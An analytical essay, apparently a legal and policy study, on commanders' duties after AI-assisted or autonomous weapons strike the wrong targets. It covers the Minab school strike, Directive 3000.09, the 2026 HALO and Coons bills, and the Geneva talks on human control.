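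The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, gives the fullest account of the strike. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall separated it from the base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The officials said the American military still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

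Staff entered the site into Maven with the old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the software to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

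Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AI's exact role is still unresolved.

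The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, although the officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been all but complete for months. The evidence for each part of the story therefore varies:

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a working school, separate from the base | Established by satellite images and by the school's own website |
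| The United States fired the missiles | Officials say so anonymously; Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| American records still listed the site as military | Officials involved in the inquiry; consistent with earlier press reports |
| An analyst recorded the changes in 2019 | Anonymous officials only |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials only; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
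| Claude helped to select or rank this target | Unknown |
| Software decided on the attack by itself | No evidence |

Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans were to blame because people had supplied the outdated data. That is compatible with over-reliance on AI, since nobody corrected the classification after the site became a school, and some staff at Central Command apparently assumed that a machine would catch such errors. The Patriot crews showed a similar automation bias, but they trusted the computer's judgment about an object on the radar, while the Central Command staff trusted the software to make a check that Palantir says it was never meant to make.

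### What the warnings would mean for notice

As officials describe it, the 2019 note seems never to have reached the people choosing targets, although press accounts refer to "ignored warnings". This matters legally because the Čelebići test is whether the information was available to the superior. A remark in a separate system, about one of many thousands of sites, was available to the American military as an institution but probably not to the commander who approved the target. If the Pentagon's report finds that somebody raised the note again during planning, or that the officers who approved the list could see it, the case for notice becomes much stronger.

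The duty to verify a target does not depend on notice, and it is usually feasible to check a recent satellite image of a building before firing at it. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed in that duty and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and a court would have to find that a particular person had the necessary state of mind.

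Commanders might have been on notice of a more general problem: they had much less time than usual, the age of their intelligence varied, and nobody was sure who was checking it. Each of those facts alone is ordinary in war, but a commander who knew all of them, and knew that staff wrongly expected Maven to find outdated entries, would have had good reason to ask for a check of the first day's targets near schools and hospitals.

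The duty to intervene is much clearer after the strike. Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Once that information reached the commanders, they knew that an outdated entry could pass through the whole process and lead to a strike that killed schoolchildren. The campaign continued, and by the end of the first month the number of targets hit had risen from 1,000 to 13,000. Commanders had a duty to check the remaining targets for similar errors, or at least to hold back those whose entries nobody had recently compared with current images. They could have done this and still used Maven for sites whose status was not in doubt.

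Palantir later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Such a check was therefore technically possible, but it may not have been available in the first days of March. Until it was, people would have had to check the intelligence themselves. The Pentagon's report should establish whether they did, and how soon. If they did not, and a second outdated entry led to another strike on civilians, the commanders could not plausibly have said that they had no warning.

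### How evidence of notice is made or lost

A commander's knowledge is usually easiest to prove from records made at the time, and targeting software could produce very detailed ones. A log can record the score or recommendation, the threshold in force, the age of the intelligence, who approved the target and how long that took. If Lavender's logs hold such data, they could show whether officers really spent 20 seconds on each name. Bills in the U.S. Congress would make some logging compulsory. But a log cannot show that the target was a civilian unless someone examines what the strike did.

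In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Sources told Abraham that the army stopped these checks for junior militants to save time, and that officers learned from the air force only whether the building had been destroyed. If so, the army could not have known whether the error rate in the field was 10 per cent or 30. Ben Daniel also reports that when a strike killed someone Lavender had marked, the army recorded that person as a "terrorist", so the software's mistakes would be counted as successes.

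The older tribunals' protection for commanders who had no warning would not cover those who knew of the 10 per cent figure when they dropped the checks, because they already had alarming information. They ended the procedure that could have confirmed it, which is close to the opposite of following it up. Their stated reason was speed. That may rebut the accusation that they deliberately avoided the truth, but it does not show that they took reasonable measures.

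Outside reports can also put commanders on notice. Once the investigation appeared in April 2024, senior Israeli officers knew of detailed allegations from their own personnel. By then, the sources said, the army had stopped generating large numbers of low-ranking targets, so the allegations were relevant mainly to the duty to investigate and punish. The IDF says it examines exceptional incidents. According to Ben Daniel, by August 2026 it had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had stood trial.

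The American military built up civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams mapped where civilians were, proposed less dangerous ways to attack, and came to review targets routinely, though no rule required these reviews. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the school before the strike on it, and officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

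The cuts also limited what commanders could learn afterwards. Thirteen thousand targets in a month is about 430 a day. One person working ten hours a day could spend 84 seconds on each, while ten people dividing the work could spend about 14 minutes. A team of ten could have concentrated on targets near homes and schools and followed up reports of civilian deaths, though it would not have examined every target closely.

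Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. A commander who wants to know about mistakes can ask for such features and keep enough staff to read the reports. A commander who has dismissed those staff will receive fewer warnings, but under the "should have known" standard, the lack of warnings may count against the commander.

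## United States rules: Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 bills

American commanders must also follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the latest public version dates from January 2023. The directive deals mainly with design, testing and approval. It affects whether a commander will be able to stop a weapon, but it does not require the commander to stop one that has just killed the wrong people. In 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive, and senators proposed several laws, one of which comes close to requiring that.

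### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack. American diplomats in Geneva have preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control".

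A June 2026 NOTUS article, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That doesn't match the directive's text, which sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further human action.

The more specific requirements are:

- **Limits on each engagement.** The weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing.
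- **A way to switch it off.** Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.
- **Testing and correction.** Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
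- **Senior review.** Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Directive 3000.09 exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review. One kind defends bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises, so a system like the Patriot would probably not need review. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The semi-autonomous exemption depends on both whether the weapon could work autonomously and whether the military ever intends it to. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions.

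Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons. The criticism is hard to dispute on accountability, because the directive requires people who authorise or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war but does not explain who is responsible when a weapon kills somebody by mistake.

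### After an unintended engagement

The directive's term for what happened to the first bus in the worked example is "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term appears in goals for design and testing, but no provision of the directive requires a commander to ground the weapon after such an engagement, report it or warn other units. A separate directive on the law of war covers the reporting of suspected violations.

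The rule on ending engagements would not have helped the passengers. The drone was flying in the right area at the right time, and it dived because its software had classified the bus as an armoured vehicle. It would have had no signal that it had gone outside its limits. The rule also covers only engagements in progress, so it would not have applied to the next morning's launch.

Other provisions would give the colonel some reason to stop:

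1. The combatant commanders, who run American operations around the world, must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and approval. If the road carries far more civilian traffic than the test range did, flights over it are arguably outside what the tests support.
2. An autonomous weapon that needed senior review needs another one if its algorithms or intended surroundings become substantially different from what officials approved. A major software correction could therefore take a long time to reach the field, which makes it more important to restrict or ground the drone in the meantime.
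3. The part of the military that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing. But the directive does not require the owner to pass its findings to the commander in the field. At Dhahran in 1991, the engineers who understood the Patriot's clock fault never told its crews how many hours were too many.

The directive's glossary might also help a commander who chose to fly again. Under the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never firing. This is sensible, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing. But the glossary gives no figure, and an error rate that is acceptable in general does not excuse an error that the commander could easily have prevented. The rule of precautions, which binds American forces as customary law, still applies to each attack.

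### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

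The administration argues that the United States must move faster because rivals are moving quickly and American procedures are too slow. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

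NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine states that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems", but also that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas.

Part of this argument is strong. Missile defence already moves too fast for a person to approve every step, and an army that takes years to approve a weapon may also take years to approve its correction. But the argument only supports getting weapons to troops sooner, not continuing to use one that has just killed civilians. Suspending that weapon does not have to delay any other.

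A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could weaken the reviews and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. He added that this possible response gives adversaries a reason to cause such incidents by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon fielded too quickly.

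Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's unit for autonomous weapons, had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. Hegseth had already cut most of the military's civilian-harm staff. About a week after asking, Gallego told NOTUS he had not heard back.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys, though he thought Congress should require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force. The Patriot is a reason to doubt that trust, because in 2003 the Army sent it to war with a misidentification problem that Army testers had already found.

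The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander for the new command by 7 January and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

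The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what a new text would contain. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's actions and their results and "take corrective action as needed". A rewrite that followed this definition would keep the operator's means of stopping a weapon, and might improve on the present text by requiring someone to monitor outcomes. But the memorandum does not specify when a commander must take corrective action. It also does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a new text may or may not keep that phrase.

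The Pentagon was also in dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude. In January Hegseth required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". Trump's memorandum now tells agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system troops depend on. A supplier that found a dangerous fault could still warn the military, but only the military could switch the system off.

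### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697, the HALO Act) three days after Trump signed the memorandum. The bill would turn much of the directive into law and add to it. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets.

For each engagement or class of engagements, the defense secretary must make sure that one commander is accountable, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target. On paper, this answers Sparrow's question about who is responsible. But the commander is accountable "under applicable military and international laws", which still require a guilty mind for most war crimes. Naming the colonel in advance would not make the colonel a war criminal if the weapon unexpectedly hit the first bus.

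The designated commander might not be the colonel, because the bill defines the role as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a four-star general, who would be accountable for thousands of engagements and able to review almost none of them. Schiff may have meant the most senior officer who directs the mission, but the definition would need rewording to make that clear.

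**Ending engagements.** The weapon must keep to a set time, area and group of targets. If it can't, it must end the engagement, and an operator and a commander must assess what was deficient and recommend changes before anyone starts preparing to engage again. Under the directive, a weapon in the same situation can continue as soon as an operator gives it new input.

This clause comes closer than any other American text to requiring a commander to stand a weapon down. A bus is plainly outside a target set of armoured vehicles, so the colonel could read the clause as forbidding the next morning's flights until the evaluation is complete. But the clause governs how engineers must design the weapon, and a drone that has mistaken a bus for an armoured vehicle can't detect that it has broken its limits. A colonel who read the clause narrowly could therefore launch again.

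The bill also requires the commander's review before any action "likely to result in unintended engagement". If each drone has a 1.5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, the colonel could argue that an unintended engagement is not likely.

The weapon must record its targeting data, its decision logic and its operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. These records could show what an officer saw before approving a strike, which is in dispute in the reports about Lavender. The clause does not require anyone to carry out the review.

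**Lost communications.** If an armed unmanned platform loses contact, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no such rule. If a loitering munition counts as a "platform", this would largely rule out the version of the drone in the worked example that nobody can contact after launch. Even if the commander could not reach a drone to stop it, it would at least stop choosing new targets.

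The Pentagon must monitor each weapon continuously, as far as possible, for changes that call for more testing or legal review. The directive already contains much the same duty, but a defense secretary can rewrite a directive, unlike a statute.

The rest of the bill contains several reporting duties:

- The Pentagon's test office must keep a central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour.
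- Every six months the defense secretary must give Congress a detailed account of critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians.
- Every six months the secretary must also list the weapons in use that do not comply with the law, explain any reasons for keeping them and set out a plan to correct or retire them.
- Staff who work with military AI must be able to report concerns to oversight officials, confidentially in most cases.

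The last section contains the only explicit order to stop using a weapon. Within 180 days of the Act taking effect, the secretary must review the covered weapons already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that cannot be confirmed as compliant. Yet the same paragraph asks the secretary to give Congress any justification for "continued use" until the weapon complies, so it is unclear whether use must end. The review also happens only once and checks only whether a weapon complies with the Act. If a weapon passed and then killed a bus full of people a year later, this section would not require anyone to stop using it.

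One exemption works better. Defences against incoming missiles and shells are exempt from most of the bill when a human has no time to authorise each shot, but only if death or serious injury is not "a reasonably foreseeable consequence". A battery like the Patriot might qualify at first, if its software counts as AI. Once it had shot down a friendly jet, further deaths would be foreseeable and it would presumably lose the exemption, so the first failure would change the legal position much as notice does.

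Another exemption covers systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so software that did what Lavender reportedly did might fall outside most of the bill.

The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. It does not appear to have moved since.

### The Coons bill and the defence bill

Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have proposed a bill more favourable to autonomous weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would make it Pentagon policy to maximise the use of autonomy and AI, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Operators would have to keep a way to deactivate a weapon that shows "unintended or illegal behavior". The bill would also ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate levels of human judgment.

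The bill sets two such levels. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 is for weapons that pose a moderate to high risk. The bill defines them by risk and does not explain how much judgment each one calls for.

An official must verify each weapon before development and again before fielding, and each verification lasts three years. After that, the weapon must go through the process again as if the military had never deployed it. This would force a new review of old weapons, but an unlawful killing would not end a verification early, so if the drone hit its first bus a month after passing, its verification would still have nearly three years left.

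The bill also exempts a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. This test is close to Heller's, which compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers. But nothing requires the secretary to repeat the comparison after the weapon has killed civilians, when its result is most likely to have changed.

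Parts of the Coons bill may become law through the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version contains similar bans on certain uses of AI and the same phrase, "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

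The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported in June. Depending on the wording, the directive might then cover software such as Maven.

The Senate committee has approved its bill. Congress had still not settled the final text in October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

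### Notice and the duty to stop

The table compares what each measure would do once a weapon has hit the wrong people.

| Measure | Information it would produce | What it would require someone to stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Monitoring by the weapon's owner | An engagement outside its limits, unless an operator gives new input | Latest public text; rewrite overdue |
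| Trump's memorandum | None directly | Nothing, though the government must be able to take corrective action | In force |
| HALO Act | Engagement records, incident repository, reports every six months | An engagement outside its limits, until a commander evaluates it; existing weapons that fail a one-off review | In committee since June |
| Coons bill | Monitoring and an annual report | An engagement outside its limits, unless an operator gives new input | Introduced in 2026 |
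| Senate committee's defence bill | Incident reports to Congress | Nothing specific after an incident | Approved in committee; not final in October |

The HALO Act's repository would do the most to put commanders on notice. Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's unlawful act gives notice about every robot of the same make, and a shared record of incidents would make that possible in practice. But the information has to be available to the commander, and the bill does not give field commanders access to the repository or require the test office to alert them. A report could therefore fail to reach them, just as the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab apparently never reached the people choosing targets. A four-star designated commander would find it harder to claim a lack of access to the repository.

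Reports to Congress are too slow to protect the next victims. In the worked example, a drone hit the second bus three days after the first, but the HALO Act's reports would arrive every six months. The reports would be more useful for making the Pentagon correct a fault that commanders had tolerated for longer.

None of the measures clearly requires a commander to suspend a weapon because it has hit the wrong people. The HALO Act contains most of what such a rule would need: a definition of an unintended engagement, a named commander and criteria for an evaluation. Congress could add a requirement that the commander, after an unintended engagement that kills or injures anyone, stop using weapons with the same software in similar conditions until the evaluation is complete. American military law already punishes dereliction of duty, so a court-martial could enforce the rule without proof that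 the commander meant to harm civilians.

Gallego's warning about manipulation suggests a problem with that rule. If every serious mistake automatically grounded a whole fleet, an enemy would have an incentive to trick one drone into attacking a bus. The rule could reduce that incentive by letting commanders keep the drones flying under tight restrictions, such as human approval of every target, and by letting a more senior officer lift the suspension in an emergency, with the reasons recorded.

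## The Geneva talks on human control

American diplomats have also defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Geneva, where states have argued since 2014 about how much human control the law should require over autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or hit indiscriminately. The treaty's protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Supporters of new rules want to add one on autonomous weapons.

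The treaty has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others accept. Delegates therefore tend to settle on wording that each state can read in its own way, such as "human control".

### How the phrase reached the draft text

The term "meaningful human control" came from campaigners. Article 36, a British group, used it to mean control over when, where and how people use a weapon, against what or whom, and with what effects. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum to the Geneva delegates, counted at least nine states mentioning human control at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 in 2015. Most of them supported the idea or wanted to explore it. The Czech Republic supported it but said the challenging part was to establish what it would entail.

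In 2019 the parties adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, which do not mention meaningful human control. Under them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and states should operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles do not specify what the person in charge must do when a weapon goes wrong.

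A group of governmental experts then met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument", the building blocks of a future agreement. The states had deliberately left open whether that agreement would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text" that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the Americans' term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control".

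On the last day, 4 September 2026, the chair proposed stopping the clock, and delegates adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. By then the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to attach "human" to both nouns, presumably to prevent anyone from arguing that software could exercise the control. Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

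### What the draft would require

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, lists five measures that states should take to ensure human judgement and control:

- They should operate the weapons "under a responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
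- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly "without human intervention".
- Someone should be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" it should destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- States should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The "and/or" in the fourth measure matters greatly to a commander who needs to intervene, because a drone that blows itself up after an hour would satisfy the measure even if nobody could reach the drone during that hour. None of the five measures requires anyone to monitor the weapon while it operates, and an operator who is not watching will rarely deactivate it in time.

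The draft is firmer on accountability. Under it, states "must ensure individual accountability" and should provide understandable controls, instructions and training, partly to reduce the risk of unintended engagements.

One clause requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of the law of war, and for taking "appropriate action". The word "may" sets a low threshold, so the strike on the first bus in the worked example would probably trigger the clause, even though nobody yet knew whether it was a breach. But the duty falls on the state and has no deadline, and "appropriate action" could mean a software correction six months later. The clause would not have required the colonel to ground the drones the next morning.

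The better argument for grounding the drones comes from another clause, which prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. A colonel who doesn't know why a drone targeted a bus cannot easily claim to anticipate what the next one will target. The colonel might reply that knowing the error rate, 1.5 per cent, is a kind of anticipation, since commanders fire artillery on a similar basis. Even so, the clause would put pressure on the colonel to limit the effects, perhaps by moving the flights to a road with no civilian traffic.

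The version adopted in September is weaker in several respects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The changes removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without explainability and traceability, it would be harder to find out why a weapon had failed, and so to decide when it was safe to use again.

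The clause on investigating incidents may also have become shorter. When the chair introduced a revised draft on 3 September, he said that one paragraph near the end now contained only "the essence that is needed", without "interfering in internal matters", according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He gave only the paragraph's number, but his description fits the clause on internal investigations better than any other.

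### Who wants what, and why

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch's memorandum gives moral, legal and practical reasons for human control. A person can understand the gravity of a decision to kill and may hold back out of empathy. People can also recognize from a tone of voice or a gesture that a target is trying to surrender. And if an operator controls an unlawful attack, a court can convict the operator.

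The memorandum also cites older treaties that limited weapons because nobody controlled them. A 1907 convention required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that their victims set off, but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect, because a good one might be able to tell a soldier from a child, which an anti-personnel mine can't do.

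The memorandum proposes a legal requirement of meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch argues that a commander could then be criminally liable for using a weapon without such control, whether or not the weapon did anything unlawful. Prosecutors would not need to show that a machine or an unsuspecting operator had committed a crime. The first launch without such control would already be an offence, so it would not matter when the commander was on notice.

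The ICRC wants bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and limits on the rest. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow the remaining weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because the status of other objects can change. An army might lawfully target a civilian bus that is carrying troops, but the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. This limit would not have saved the passengers in the worked example, because that drone was already supposed to attack only armoured vehicles. The ICRC's case against targeting people is stronger, because it cannot easily picture a realistic battle in which a weapon could do this without serious risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers.

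By September 2026, 76 states supported opening negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties. Austria, one of the most active, argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way and so weaken it. The states that resist binding rules do so for different reasons:

- **The United States** objects to the term itself. One of its officials said in 2019 that "meaningful human control" "obscures rather than clarifies" the problem, and that machines should help carry out commanders' intentions. In March 2026 its delegates refused the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. They argued that existing law does not require the stricter standards, which could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities.
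- **Russia** accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. At a preparatory meeting in September, which the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and said that these weapons could reduce harm.
- **Israel** has argued that armies already exercise appropriate human judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon, so a further requirement is unnecessary.
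- **China** supports developing rules within the CCW, by consensus. A working paper it submitted in 2022 listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons, one of which is that nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- **India** voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and has held that the subject belongs in the CCW.

Türkiye qualified the text more than most states did before joining the consensus in September. Its delegate stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, and that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. A state that reads the text this way would have no obligations beyond those already in the law of war.

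### Three meanings of control

In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people must always directly control a weapon while it selects and engages a target, or whether they can sometimes control it indirectly, for instance beforehand. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, sets out the question. The answer matters a great deal to a commander who has just learned that a weapon kills the wrong people.

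Human control can mean that a person approves each strike. Human Rights Watch is closest to this meaning, since it insists on control over individual attacks and "not simply overall operations". Strictly applied, this requirement would abolish autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without such approval. It would help a commander who knows that a weapon is likely to do harm again. The commander could tell operators what mistake to look for, and would have human subordinates, who can commit crimes.

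Human approval of a strike is only as good as the information behind it. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved the launch, and the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced approved the strikes. A commander who knows that the software makes mistakes, and that the people checking it are not catching them, has been warned about both problems, and adding another approval step would do little to fix them.

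Human control can mean **being able to interrupt** a weapon. The draft's clause on deactivation reflects this meaning, as does China's objection to weapons that nobody can terminate. This ability would help most with a weapon already in the air, such as the three drones still circling after the first bus. It also preserves the speed that makes autonomous weapons useful, because the operator steps in only when something looks wrong.

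An operator's ability to abort an attack fails if nobody is watching, if the enemy jams the radio link, or if the engagement ends before a person can react. In principle, Patriot operators could have aborted the missile that killed Nathan White, but they had almost no time to work out what was happening. After an unexplained failure, a commander can't rely on an operator to recognise the next one. The commander would also need to slow the weapon down or shorten the operator's shift.

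Human control can mean limiting a weapon's targets, and the time and place of its use, in advance. The ICRC proposes such limits for the weapons it would not ban, and the December draft includes some. This is the only meaning that would help the commander of a drone that nobody can contact after launch, because advance limits don't need a radio link. After the first bus was hit, that commander could still restrict the next flights in this way.

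The limits work only if the commander knows where the danger is. A drone that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles will do so anywhere inside its permitted area, because the limits don't change how it identifies targets. The limits also come too late for any drone already in flight. They are therefore most useful when combined with a way to interrupt the weapon.

The American and Russian positions leave the choice among these meanings to each state. A commander would then have only as much control as the state had built into the weapon, which might be too little to act on a warning. "Good faith human judgement and care" could also protect a careless commander. The colonel in the worked example honestly believed the drones were worth the risk, and a court that gave more weight to "good faith" than to "care" might accept that as a defence.

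### Miller's proposal

Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, proposed a way out of the disagreement in 2021. Matthew Miller, a U.S. Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thought that states could give "meaningful human control" a definite content by asking what commanders need in order to meet the duties they already have. Commanders don't control every pull of the trigger, he argued. They control the operation and answer for how their forces conduct it. States should therefore design autonomous weapons so that commanders can do three things:

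1. Understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain it to their troops.
2. Limit at least the time and area in which it operates.
3. Investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

How much more control the law requires would depend on the weapon and its surroundings. Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks along a road and misidentifies targets slightly more often than a person would. If the road runs through towns, the commander could restrict the weapon to open country, use it when there is little civilian traffic, set up roadblocks and mark areas where it may not fire. If it still could not tell tanks from civilian vehicles in a town, a human would have to supervise it or select its targets there. Commanders should also be able to decide beforehand what the weapon does if jamming cuts it off from its supervisor. If the mission is lawful only with supervision,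 the weapon must then stop attacking.

Miller's third requirement applies most directly to a commander on notice. He writes that the first unexpected killing may not break the law, just as a guided bomb that strays because of a guidance fault may not. But the commander must then have the cause investigated and take reasonable steps to prevent a repetition. A commander who doesn't do so and keeps using the weapon where it might malfunction breaks the law and could be criminally liable. If nobody can find out why the weapon acted as it did, Miller sees only two options: severely limiting its use or concluding that it cannot be used lawfully.

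This comes closer to a duty to stand the weapon down than anything in the Geneva draft does. Miller is writing about AI that nobody can explain, but the same reasoning should apply before an investigation has finished, when the commander knows just as little about the cause. He expects a senior headquarters with technical experts would usually have to investigate. That makes interim limits more important, because the colonel's drones are due to fly long before the headquarters can report.

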